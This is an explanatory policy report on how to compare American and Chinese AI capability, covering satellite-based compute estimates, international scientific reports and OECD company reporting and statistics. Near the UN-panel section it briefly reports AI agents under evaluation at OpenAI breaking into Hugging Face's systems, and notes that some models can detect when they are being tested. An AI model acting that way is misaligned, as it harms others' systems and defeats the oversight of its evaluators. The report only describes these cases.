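Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That share is uncertain, because the 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or from about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

The fourth step is the weakest, because no image shows what is in the racks. Cottier and Bye note that Horinger would need only about 11% of the 910Cs sold, which is plausible. But this check uses the same sales estimates that they used to estimate the chips in the buildings, so it is not independent evidence. The amount of computing a site gets from its electricity also depends on the type of chip. Pilz and colleagues estimate that xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, used about 300 MW to run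 200,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. At that rate, Horinger's 170 MW would support about 113,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000, so an indicator based on electricity alone would overstate China's computing capacity.

The 7% compares one large Chinese site with the largest site in the world, not China's total computing power with America's. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but a country can spread its chips over many smaller sites.

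Satellite images are also useful for checking companies' claims. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, July 2026) describes a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt site, equipped it entirely with Chinese chips and switched part of it on. A gigawatt is almost six times the power in use at Horinger, but it is more likely to be the site's eventual capacity than the power its chips now use. At Horinger's ratio of power to chips, a gigawatt would run about 660,000 chips. That is nearly three-quarters of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March, though Z.ai may also use other suppliers. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a reported plan for a site that would hold more chips than Horinger does today, but planned chips don't count towards China's present capacity.

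This method suits a shared indicator mainly because it needs no cooperation. China has its own satellites, and its analysts could count cooling towers in Tennessee just as Epoch AI counts them in Inner Mongolia. Neither country would have to trust the other's evaluators, as it would if it relied on CAISI's unpublished tests.

### What the counts miss

Chips that a country rents abroad are probably the largest omission. Pilz and colleagues assign each cluster to the country where it stands, even if its users are elsewhere. If the White House is right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand, the chips it used count toward Thailand's total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that researchers have a reasonably good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not how much it rents. Cloud companies don't publish the figure and, as far as the article's author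 knows, don't give it to the US government either. ChinaTalk argues that the US needs something like a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. Such a rule would reveal more about Chinese companies than American ones, so Beijing would have little reason to welcome it as part of a shared indicator.

Smuggling is another gap in these counts. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists smuggled Nvidia chips and chips rented just outside China among the main sources of Chinese progress, and describes American moves in November 2026 to block both. If those moves work, China's usable compute could fall without any change visible in satellite images.

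Smuggling on a plausible scale wouldn't reverse the ranking. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire 2028 domestic supply of this memory, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The uncertainty is about the size of the American lead, which is what governments argue about. A ratio of five to one could justify a different policy from a ratio of nine to one.

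H100-equivalents also measure only peak arithmetic speed, which leaves out much of what makes a chip useful. A chip with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Software matters too. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is often unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents of Huawei chips would therefore probably train a model more slowly than a hundred thousand H100s.

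Pilz and colleagues missed at least 80% of the world's capacity, and most of what they missed was not deliberately hidden. Smaller clusters are harder to spot than a campus such as Horinger. At Horinger's rate of power use per chip, a cluster of 10,000 Huawei chips would need only about 15 MW, not much more than the 13 MW needed by the leading AI supercomputer of 2019.

A data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model, running experiments or answering users' questions. The final training run often uses a small part of the total compute. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*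 by Josh You of Epoch AI. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, it would cost about $210 million, or 2% of Anthropic's spending that quarter.

Only the companies know how they divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish this division, gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own and describes the company's plan to let outside evaluators monitor it. A Chinese company could do the same, but neither the US nor the Chinese government could use satellite images to check the figures published by the other country's companies.

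### Compute as a proxy for capability

Even a perfect count would be a poor guide to which country has the better models. According to Wang's figures in Freedom Frequency, the United States has seven times China's compute but leads by only six to nine months. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched Grok 3 while apparently using far less training compute.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting capability out of the same hardware, has dominated recent gains. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same points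 that day and added that the company thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If a developer does train more efficiently than its competitors, an estimate of its compute based on test scores would be too high.

At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips now running at Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. Problems with Chinese software might double that time, and Huawei would have to get more than 100,000 chips to work together. Still, a single Chinese site appears to have enough raw computing power for a training run as large as those behind most of this year's Claude models. If so, even with its shortage of chips, China lags mainly for reasons other than the size of its final training runs, such as weaker methods or less compute for the experiments that improve them.

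The disclosure also undermines the popular practice of counting models above a compute threshold. A 2025 forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, extrapolated past growth and projected that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. A national table built on that threshold would leave out most of the 2026 Claude models. According to IT之家, McCandlish made a similar point about regulation, saying that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models and that Anthropic has since June recommended 10²⁵ instead.

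A lower threshold is also harder to monitor, because a cluster of 10,000 Huawei 910Cs could perform 10²⁵ operations in under six weeks, and such clusters are small enough to escape notice. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Some plans assume that governments can watch every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, but the size needed shrinks as methods improve.

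There are good reasons to keep compute as one indicator. A reply to backslashN points out that a claim about "most" Claude models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The benefit of better methods also depends partly on hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a method gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP. A country with fewer chips might therefore gain less from the same idea. Kaplan also still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

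Compute is probably a better guide to what a country could do next than to what its models can do now. Parrack argues that as AI takes over more research, extra chips will act like extra researchers by running more experiments at once. The same chips also do more work each year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so hardware counts alone would have left out much of the growth.

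Parrack treats the nine-to-one advantage as a reason for Washington to feel able to slow down. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, in which case the national totals would overstate the American lead. The same figure could also increase the pressure on China to race while easing it on the United States. If Chinese leaders believed that compute would soon turn into a decisive lead, an accurate count could persuade them that they had little time left.

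## What international scientific reports say about where nations stand

Most published figures on national AI capability come from private trackers or from American and British government testers, and the Chinese government has little reason to treat either as neutral. Two international projects, the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draw on a wider group that includes both American and Chinese scientists. Both aim to give governments a common body of evidence, and they have largely done so for the risks of AI. But the Safety Report says little about where nations stand, and the UN panel mostly repeats the private trackers' figures.

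### How the International AI Safety Report works

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a scientific assessment of advanced AI. The first full edition of the resulting report came out in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. The British government commissioned the report, and UK AISI houses its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). UK AISI also tests Chinese models alongside CAISI.

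Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project and has final responsibility for the text. A team of more than 30 people writes it. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a fuller draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups, and an Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees. Bengio and colleagues say the writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", so a nominee can suggest a correction but can't veto a sentence. The nominees give only technical feedback, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

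Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one adviser for the 2026 edition, according to the abstract by Bengio and colleagues. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. China also nominated an adviser, and two of the senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Chinese companies had less influence than American ones. The listed reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none of the leading Chinese developers.

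The United States nominated nobody in 2026. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (equitablefutures, 2026), a commentary that draws on a TIME article, reports that the country had backed the 2025 edition. It quotes Bengio as saying that the US government gave feedback on earlier versions of the 2026 text but "declined to sign the final version". Bengio called the move largely symbolic. The report still drew on American expertise, since many of its writers and reviewers work at American universities and companies.

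Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. China accepted the process by nominating an adviser, but it did not endorse the findings.

TIME could not establish whether Washington disliked the content or was withdrawing from international cooperation more broadly. If Washington objects mainly to multilateral bodies, it might still accept shared figures negotiated directly with Beijing, as it accepted a bilateral channel for AI incidents in September 2026. If it objects to outsiders assessing American AI, it would resist a bilateral arrangement too.

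### What the Safety Report says about countries

Neither the executive summary of the 2026 edition nor its chapter on capabilities ranks countries. The chapter's most direct statement about national standing is a parenthetical remark, in a passage on electricity supply, that most frontier models are being developed in the United States. A table of example language systems lists 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, without giving their countries or scores. Five of the 12 are Chinese.

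The passages on compute describe the world's largest training runs, not national totals. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year and that the largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Their examples of investment are American, including Meta's plan to spend $65 billion and OpenAI's to spend $500 billion. A reader could infer that the United States has more computing power than China, but would find no Chinese figure for comparison. The chapter also mentions export controls on advanced chips as a possible barrier to developing and using AI, without naming any countries.

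The chapter illustrates distillation with one DeepSeek model learning from another. It notes that the method can spread advanced capabilities even from closed models, but does not discuss which countries gain or lose.

The report treats open-weight models similarly. The executive summary says that they help developers with few resources, but that nobody can recall them after release and users can remove their safeguards more easily. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, summarises the full section on these models in the same terms. These warnings apply to most of the leading Chinese models, but they concern a type of release and not a nationality, so Chinese advisers can accept them without accepting a judgement on China.

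Bengio and colleagues' approach gives little basis for ranking countries, though they do not present it as a policy of avoiding rankings. They narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier, and a capable model poses much the same risk wherever its developer is based. They also argue that performance varies too much between tasks for a single metric to capture it easily, and that there is no widely accepted way to classify capabilities. Both arguments would also count against a national score.

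The chapter relies heavily on Epoch AI, a private tracker, which supplied data for all its charts of test scores, training compute and company revenue. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the lead author of the paper behind the ECI, was also a member of the chapter's writing group. The charts may still be accurate, but a government that distrusted Epoch AI would have little reason to trust its data more because the chapter uses it.

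### Membership of the UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, along with an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms. The panel assesses existing research and, like the Safety Report, does not prescribe policy.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists two members from the United States and two from China. All serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. American companies have a larger presence than the nationalities suggest. Four of the panel's members work mainly for big American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its author, Tony Oweke, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

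The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States had requested the recorded vote and objected to the panel's existence. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc and China, regretted that a vote had been held.

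In 2026, China supported both scientific projects, while the United States, whose companies lead, supported neither. A shared indicator needs both governments. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for the panel's work. Neither China nor the United States is a listed donor, so funding does not explain the difference.

### National figures in the UN panel's first report

The UN panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting, so that governments could use it at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, described the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded.

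Unlike the Safety Report's capabilities chapter, it compares countries directly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not collect the figures itself:

| Figure in the UN report | Data behind it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI supercomputer performance: United States 75%, China 15% | Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | At least 80% of the world's capacity |
| Notable models in 2025: United States 59, China 35, rest of the world 13 | Stanford HAI | How capable each model is |
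| Annual rate of capital spending by five American companies, early 2026: about $650 billion | Epoch AI | A separate figure for China |
| Annual rate of revenue at leading AI companies, 2026: about $73 billion | Epoch AI | Every Chinese developer except Z.ai |

China looks much further behind on the first measure than on the second. It has a fifth as much computing power as the United States but produced nearly three-fifths as many notable models. The panel reports both figures and does not try to reconcile them.

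The computing figure also loses its qualifications as the report repeats it. In the body of the UN report, it describes the 500 "largest-known" clusters. In the executive summary, it describes the world's top 500, and a chart caption gives the United States "close to 75%" of global AI compute capacity. The caption goes far beyond the data by presenting an estimate from a fraction of the world's clusters as a UN finding about all of them, although the true American share may be close to 75%. The data were also 16 months old when the report was published. They imply a ratio of five to one, while estimates from late 2026 put it at seven or nine to one.

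The report reproduces Epoch AI's chart of the ECI, which shows the world's best score rising by 15.3 points a year since April 2024. It omits the American lead over China that Epoch AI calculates from the same scores, and gives no gap between countries in months. On open models, the panel praises China's "highly competitive alternative ecosystem", naming Alibaba's Qwen and two DeepSeek models, and also mentions developers in France, the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. The report does not compare any of these countries' open models with the best closed models.

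The report mainly distinguishes the two leading countries from everyone else. The panel stresses that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. This emphasis is reasonable for a body that serves nearly 200 governments, most of which will never build a frontier model, but it does little to correct what the American and Chinese governments believe about each other.

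Politics affects the wording even though no government approved it. The panel places the chip designer Nvidia in the United States but locates TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, in "East Asia". It may have chosen the phrase to avoid the dispute over Taiwan's status, although it also gives only a region, Europe, for the Dutch company ASML. The dispute would be harder to avoid in a table of national chip production.

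Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel, apparently trying to be neutral, defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who develop and train it, and that this omission is itself political. If a definition of AI can be criticized as political, a ranking of countries certainly would be.

### What government approval would add and cost

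The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for a scientific report that governments accept. Scientists write its assessments, but governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as a rival's propaganda.

Neither AI project has this step. Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations says developing countries wanted governments to give the UN panel some administrative guidance, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The founding resolution ended up vague and did not set out how the panel should make its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a body of all member states sets these rules, including those for preparing and approving reports.

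Line-by-line approval by governments could have improved the UN report's national figures. American and Chinese officials would have had good reason to notice that the report presented a share of known clusters as a share of global capacity. They might also have asked why a chart of leading AI companies' revenue included Z.ai but not Alibaba or ByteDance.

It would also have taken far longer. An IPCC assessment cycle lasts six to seven years, partly because drafts go through so much review. Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A six-year cycle ending in July 2026 would have begun more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

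AI figures go out of date even in annual reports. The Safety Report, which used evidence published before December 2025, put GPT-5 at about 25% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. It also cited a forecast that gave models an even chance of reaching 75% on the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems by 2030. Five months later, the UN panel put the best score at 88%, on a version that includes research-level problems. Estimates of the gap between countries can change even faster, as Epoch AI's did in the second half of 2025.

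Government approval would probably also make the reports less blunt. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel published an unedited version of its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. The brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been neglected, and it warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It is hard to imagine Washington approving such a verdict on an incident at an American company within weeks, or Beijing approving a similar one about DeepSeek. The speed also had a drawback, since thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

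Governments could agree once on the method for a table of national figures, including which clusters or models to count and how to date them, and let scientists publish the results without seeking approval for every number. Most of the delay would then come before the first edition. The method would still need periodic revision as tests became too easy, and governments would have to negotiate each revision.

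### Agreement on risks

The two reports agree closely on the evidence about risk. Both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late. Both find that developers know much more about their models than governments do, that training data may have included test questions, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. Any shared indicator based on test scores would have to deal with these problems, so it helps that scientists from both countries have endorsed the same list.

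This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the reports are not independent. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and at least two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma. Three of the six figures in the UN report use Epoch AI data, as do three charts in the Safety Report's first chapter. If Epoch AI made an error, both reports could repeat it and appear to confirm each other.

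Chinese institutions have treated the UN report as legitimate. Xinhua, the state news agency, relayed the findings without objection in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), and Fudan University called the panel a high-level collaboration mechanism in *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Neither response shows that officials in Beijing accept or use the 75% and 15% figures.

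The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI recognises race pressure as a danger, and writes that rapid, coordinated action on shared standards could help to avoid a "race to the bottom" between companies and between countries. But the resolution that created the panel limits its work to the non-military domain, so its reports cannot assess the rival capabilities that defence ministries worry about most. The same restriction will apply to the next annual report, which is due before the second dialogue, announced on the panel's *Preliminary Report* page for May 2027 in New York.

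## OECD company reporting and official AI statistics

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report take most of their figures from private trackers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, gathers some of its own. It publishes AI companies' reports on how they manage risk and keeps statistics on AI chips, investment and abilities. The company reports don't measure capability, and although the statistics measure parts of it, none gives a usable comparison of American and Chinese AI.

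### The code and the questionnaire

The company reports grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large democracies began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on developers to take 11 voluntary actions:

1. Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout development.
2. Find and fix weaknesses and misuse after release.
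3. Publicly report what their systems can and cannot do.
4. Share information about risks and incidents.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
6. Invest in security, including protection against insiders.
7. Help users to identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
8. Prioritise research on safety and security.
9. Prioritise AI that addresses problems such as climate change and disease.
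10. Help to develop international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property.

Action 3 comes closest to a capability indicator. Under it, companies should publish a report with every significant release. The report should cover what the system can do, its main limitations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave.

The G7 asked the OECD to monitor how companies apply the code. In summer 2024 the OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) lists the ten countries, and China is not among them. The final version of the questionnaire opened in February 2025. It has 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as risk assessment, security, governance and safety research (Bogen, Kerry and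 colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026).

The Hiroshima Process code of conduct calls for companies to report their AI systems' capabilities. In the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the question on this covers whether a company publishes documentation on its systems' capabilities and limitations, how often it updates it and what the documentation includes, so a company can answer in full without giving any test scores.

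The OECD publishes every report in full under the company's name. Its staff first check that the company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not check whether the answers are true, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, and a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove a company that gave inaccurate information or acted contrary to its own report, but someone outside the OECD would usually have to discover the problem first.

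The OECD states beside its list of reports that companies must also leave out confidential and proprietary information. Many developers treat details of the compute used for their models as confidential or proprietary.

### Answers from OpenAI and Anthropic

The first question is how a company defines and classifies AI risks. OpenAI answers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it tracks dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework and records the level of each in a scorecard. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it can release a model rated "High" or further develop one rated "Critical".

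A foreign government could learn from this answer what OpenAI has promised to do when a model becomes dangerous, but not how close any model was to that point, because the answer doesn't include any model's rating.

OpenAI is more specific about red-teaming. Before releasing GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. These figures show how much effort OpenAI put into testing, but readers have to follow a link to the model's system card, the technical document OpenAI published with it, to learn what the testers found.

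Anthropic relied on links far more heavily. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 33 of the 39 answers are little more than links to its own website, mostly to its Transparency Hub. On capabilities, Anthropic links to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Readers can find test scores there, but Anthropic chose the tests, and another company's system card might contain different ones. Bogen and colleagues add that companies can change or delete the linked pages, which makes it hard to follow their practices over time.

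### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. They came from frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but also from telecoms companies, consultancies and a Korean preparatory school, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*.

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025) analysed 20 reports for the OECD. Larger technology companies tended to have more advanced methods for evaluating risk. According to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the analysis, developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The reports were hard to compare because the participants were so varied, according to the same summary.

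Bogen and colleagues were more critical. The 24 reports they reviewed ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on models. Most did not clearly distinguish current practices from plans, and the reports rarely included error rates or benchmark results. These criticisms are more credible because the researchers had no obvious reason to be hard on the industry. Brookings, one of the two American think tanks behind the study, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business.

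The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, mainly to attract smaller companies. It has a simpler format, covers AI agents, and has different questions for model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI. None of the main changes the OECD (2026) announced involves test scores or compute.

By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report. About 20 of them had done so by the end of November, when the OECD listed 35 reports for 2026, up from 25 in 2025. Ten of the 35 came from France, which had none the year before and held the G7 presidency when the revised version came out. Of the 19 organisations reporting for the first time, the Canadian company Cohere was the only well-known developer of general-purpose models, so the growth adds little to what governments know about frontier AI.

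| Developer | Based in | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Reported | Reported |
| Anthropic | United States | Reported | Reported |
| Microsoft | United States | Reported | Reported |
| Google | United States | Reported | Probably reported |
| Amazon | United States | Reported | Pledged, no report yet |
| Meta, xAI | United States | No report | No report |
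| Cohere | Canada | No report | Reported |
| Mistral | France | No report | Pledged, no report yet |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai | China | Not eligible | Not eligible |

No Chinese company has reported, and the rules exclude companies based in China. An organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD, has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, or belongs to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that the OECD supports. China meets none of these conditions. Meta and xAI are eligible but have not taken part.

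The OECD's next review will draw on reports received by 1 September 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

### What companies could add

Two companies could give identical answers about their procedures even if one had a far more capable model. A careful company with a weak model would also look better than a careless one with a strong model. That is reasonable for a framework about managing risk, but it means that collecting more reports would not show who is ahead.

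The reports could still ease race pressure by showing companies that their rivals are being careful, which would give them less reason to cut corners. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a rival's precautions matter as much as its capability. The current reports can't provide much assurance, because nobody checks them and no Chinese developer takes part.

Bogen and colleagues recommend adding quantitative measures and stating which parts of a report outsiders have audited. To cover capability as well, the OECD could ask for a short form on each major model that gives the model's release date, results on a fixed set of tests, a range for training compute and the names of any outside testers. The revised questionnaire makes this easier because the OECD can now direct these questions to model developers alone.

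Developers already publish many test scores, so copying them into a form would take little work, but agreeing on the same tests would be harder. Participants in the first round strongly objected to any ranking of their reports, telling the OECD that it could penalise honesty and deter participation. Companies also objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested scoring the reports. A table of test results would in effect rank companies, even if the OECD did not present it as a ranking.

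Compute figures would probably meet more resistance, because they can reveal a company's costs and how efficiently it trains models. American developers would also be giving these figures to Chinese rivals that gave nothing in return.

Companies that dislike the questions can decline to report. Seventeen organisations helped design the original framework, but fewer than half of them had submitted a report when Bogen and colleagues wrote. Bogen and colleagues do see one reason for careful developers to accept comparison, since reporting does little for their reputation if readers can't tell their practices from anyone else's. That argument is stronger for safety practices than for compute.

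### Counting cloud regions

The OECD's compute statistics look more like a national indicator. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting cloud regions, the areas in which a cloud company groups the data centres it rents computers from to customers. Researchers use the companies' public websites and customer interfaces to record which AI chips a customer can rent in each region, then add up the regions in each country.

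The method covers nine companies that account for over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services. A smaller pilot in 2023 covered six companies and found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*. Of these regions, 101 were in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD countries had chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more had only chips suitable for running them.

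A study described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* also counted cloud regions and found 132 with AI chips, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. The American lead over China is only 1.2 to one by this count, compared with 4.8 to one in Pilz and colleagues' data on known computing clusters and seven or nine to one in estimates from late 2026. The lead looks small because each region counts once, whether it has a hundred AI chips or a hundred thousand. The count also leaves out clusters that companies build for their own use.

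The OECD has since automated the count and made it more detailed. Its software regularly queries the interfaces through which customers rent computers from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, the European company Exoscale and three Chinese companies, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. The unit is now the availability zone, a subdivision of a cloud region. The OECD puts each type of chip in one of four tiers:

| Tier | Train a model | Fine-tune a model (adjust an existing one) | Run a model | Example |
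|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nvidia H100 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Nvidia V100 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Nvidia T4 |
| 4 | No | No | No | Nvidia Tesla P4 |

Each zone takes the tier of the best chip it offers, so a single better chip can move it from tier 3 to tier 1. Tier 1 ranges from Nvidia's A100 to its much faster B300.

The OECD then divides the number of zones a country has in each tier by its total number of zones. Suppose one country has a single zone with a few tier 1 chips, and another has 100 zones, 40 of them with thousands of tier 1 chips each. The first country's tier 1 share is 100% and the second's is 40%, so using these shares to compare computing power would rank the two countries in the wrong order.

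The data also have large gaps in company coverage. The OECD plans to add Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave, but the data currently omit Huawei's cloud and contain nothing on private sites such as SpaceX's Colossus 2.

The OECD acknowledges that its data show whether a type of chip is available but not how many there are, and it hopes to add estimates of energy use and data centre capacity. The existing figures still serve their main purpose, which is to help governments see whether companies and universities can rent AI chips in their own country.

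The OECD's data collection method is its most useful feature for a shared indicator. The queries use ordinary customer access, so a Chinese or American institute could repeat them for the other country's zones. The OECD can also include Chinese cloud companies without requesting anything from the Chinese government.

### Investment figures

The United States has a much larger lead in the OECD's investment figures. In February 2026, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann told a summit in India that AI companies had received $259 billion, or 61% of the world's venture capital, up from 30% three years earlier. American companies accounted for 75% of the value of AI deals, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). That share would be about $194 billion, leaving about $65 billion for all other countries, including China.

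Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in return for shares. It excludes direct government spending. It also excludes what established companies spend from their own revenue, which is far larger. Cormann said that big technology companies planned to invest almost $750 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. A country that develops AI mainly through large companies and state funding will therefore look weaker on this measure than it is, and that probably applies more to China than to the United States.

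The day before this speech, the OECD released an AI Index, which is easy to confuse with Stanford HAI's report of almost the same name. The OECD's index tracks how far governments have carried out its policy recommendation on AI and does not rate their countries' models.

### Comparing AI with people

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in trial form in 2025, measure AI's capabilities against those of humans but do not compare one country's AI with another's. The nine scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, learning and memory, critical thinking (including about one's own thinking), vision, handling objects, and robot intelligence.

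Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with a search engine, and level 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. A core group of 30 experts helped build the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. The scales are based on test results where these existed and on expert judgement elsewhere, including for much of the creativity and social interaction scales.

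Human abilities change little, so the OECD's scales should stay useful longer than benchmarks on which models soon reach top scores. The scales also cover robotics, which indexes of language models leave out. But the OECD finalized the first ratings in November 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. It planned a first update for early 2026, a monthly expert survey that year and work on new tests in 2027. Even annual updates would be slow for a field in which estimates of the US–China gap can double within six months.

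The ratings describe the state of the art across all AI systems, so they can't be assigned to a country. The OECD could rate American and Chinese systems separately, but this probably wouldn't help much, because the OECD's levels mark large differences in kind and a lag of several months would often leave both countries on the same level. Governments would then see a tie where tests show an American lead, which could add to race pressure.

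The OECD intends the scales mainly for education and employment policy. *The OECD AI exposure measure* applies them to occupations and calculates an "AI Capability Gap" for each one. This gap is between current AI capabilities and those the job requires, not between countries.

### The OECD as a neutral host

The OECD has some of what a shared indicator needs. It has long experience of making national statistics comparable, and it already has an agreed definition of an AI system and a common classification of chips. Leading American developers also report to it voluntarily. Their participation matters because the US government voted against the UN's scientific panel and did not back the latest International AI Safety Report.

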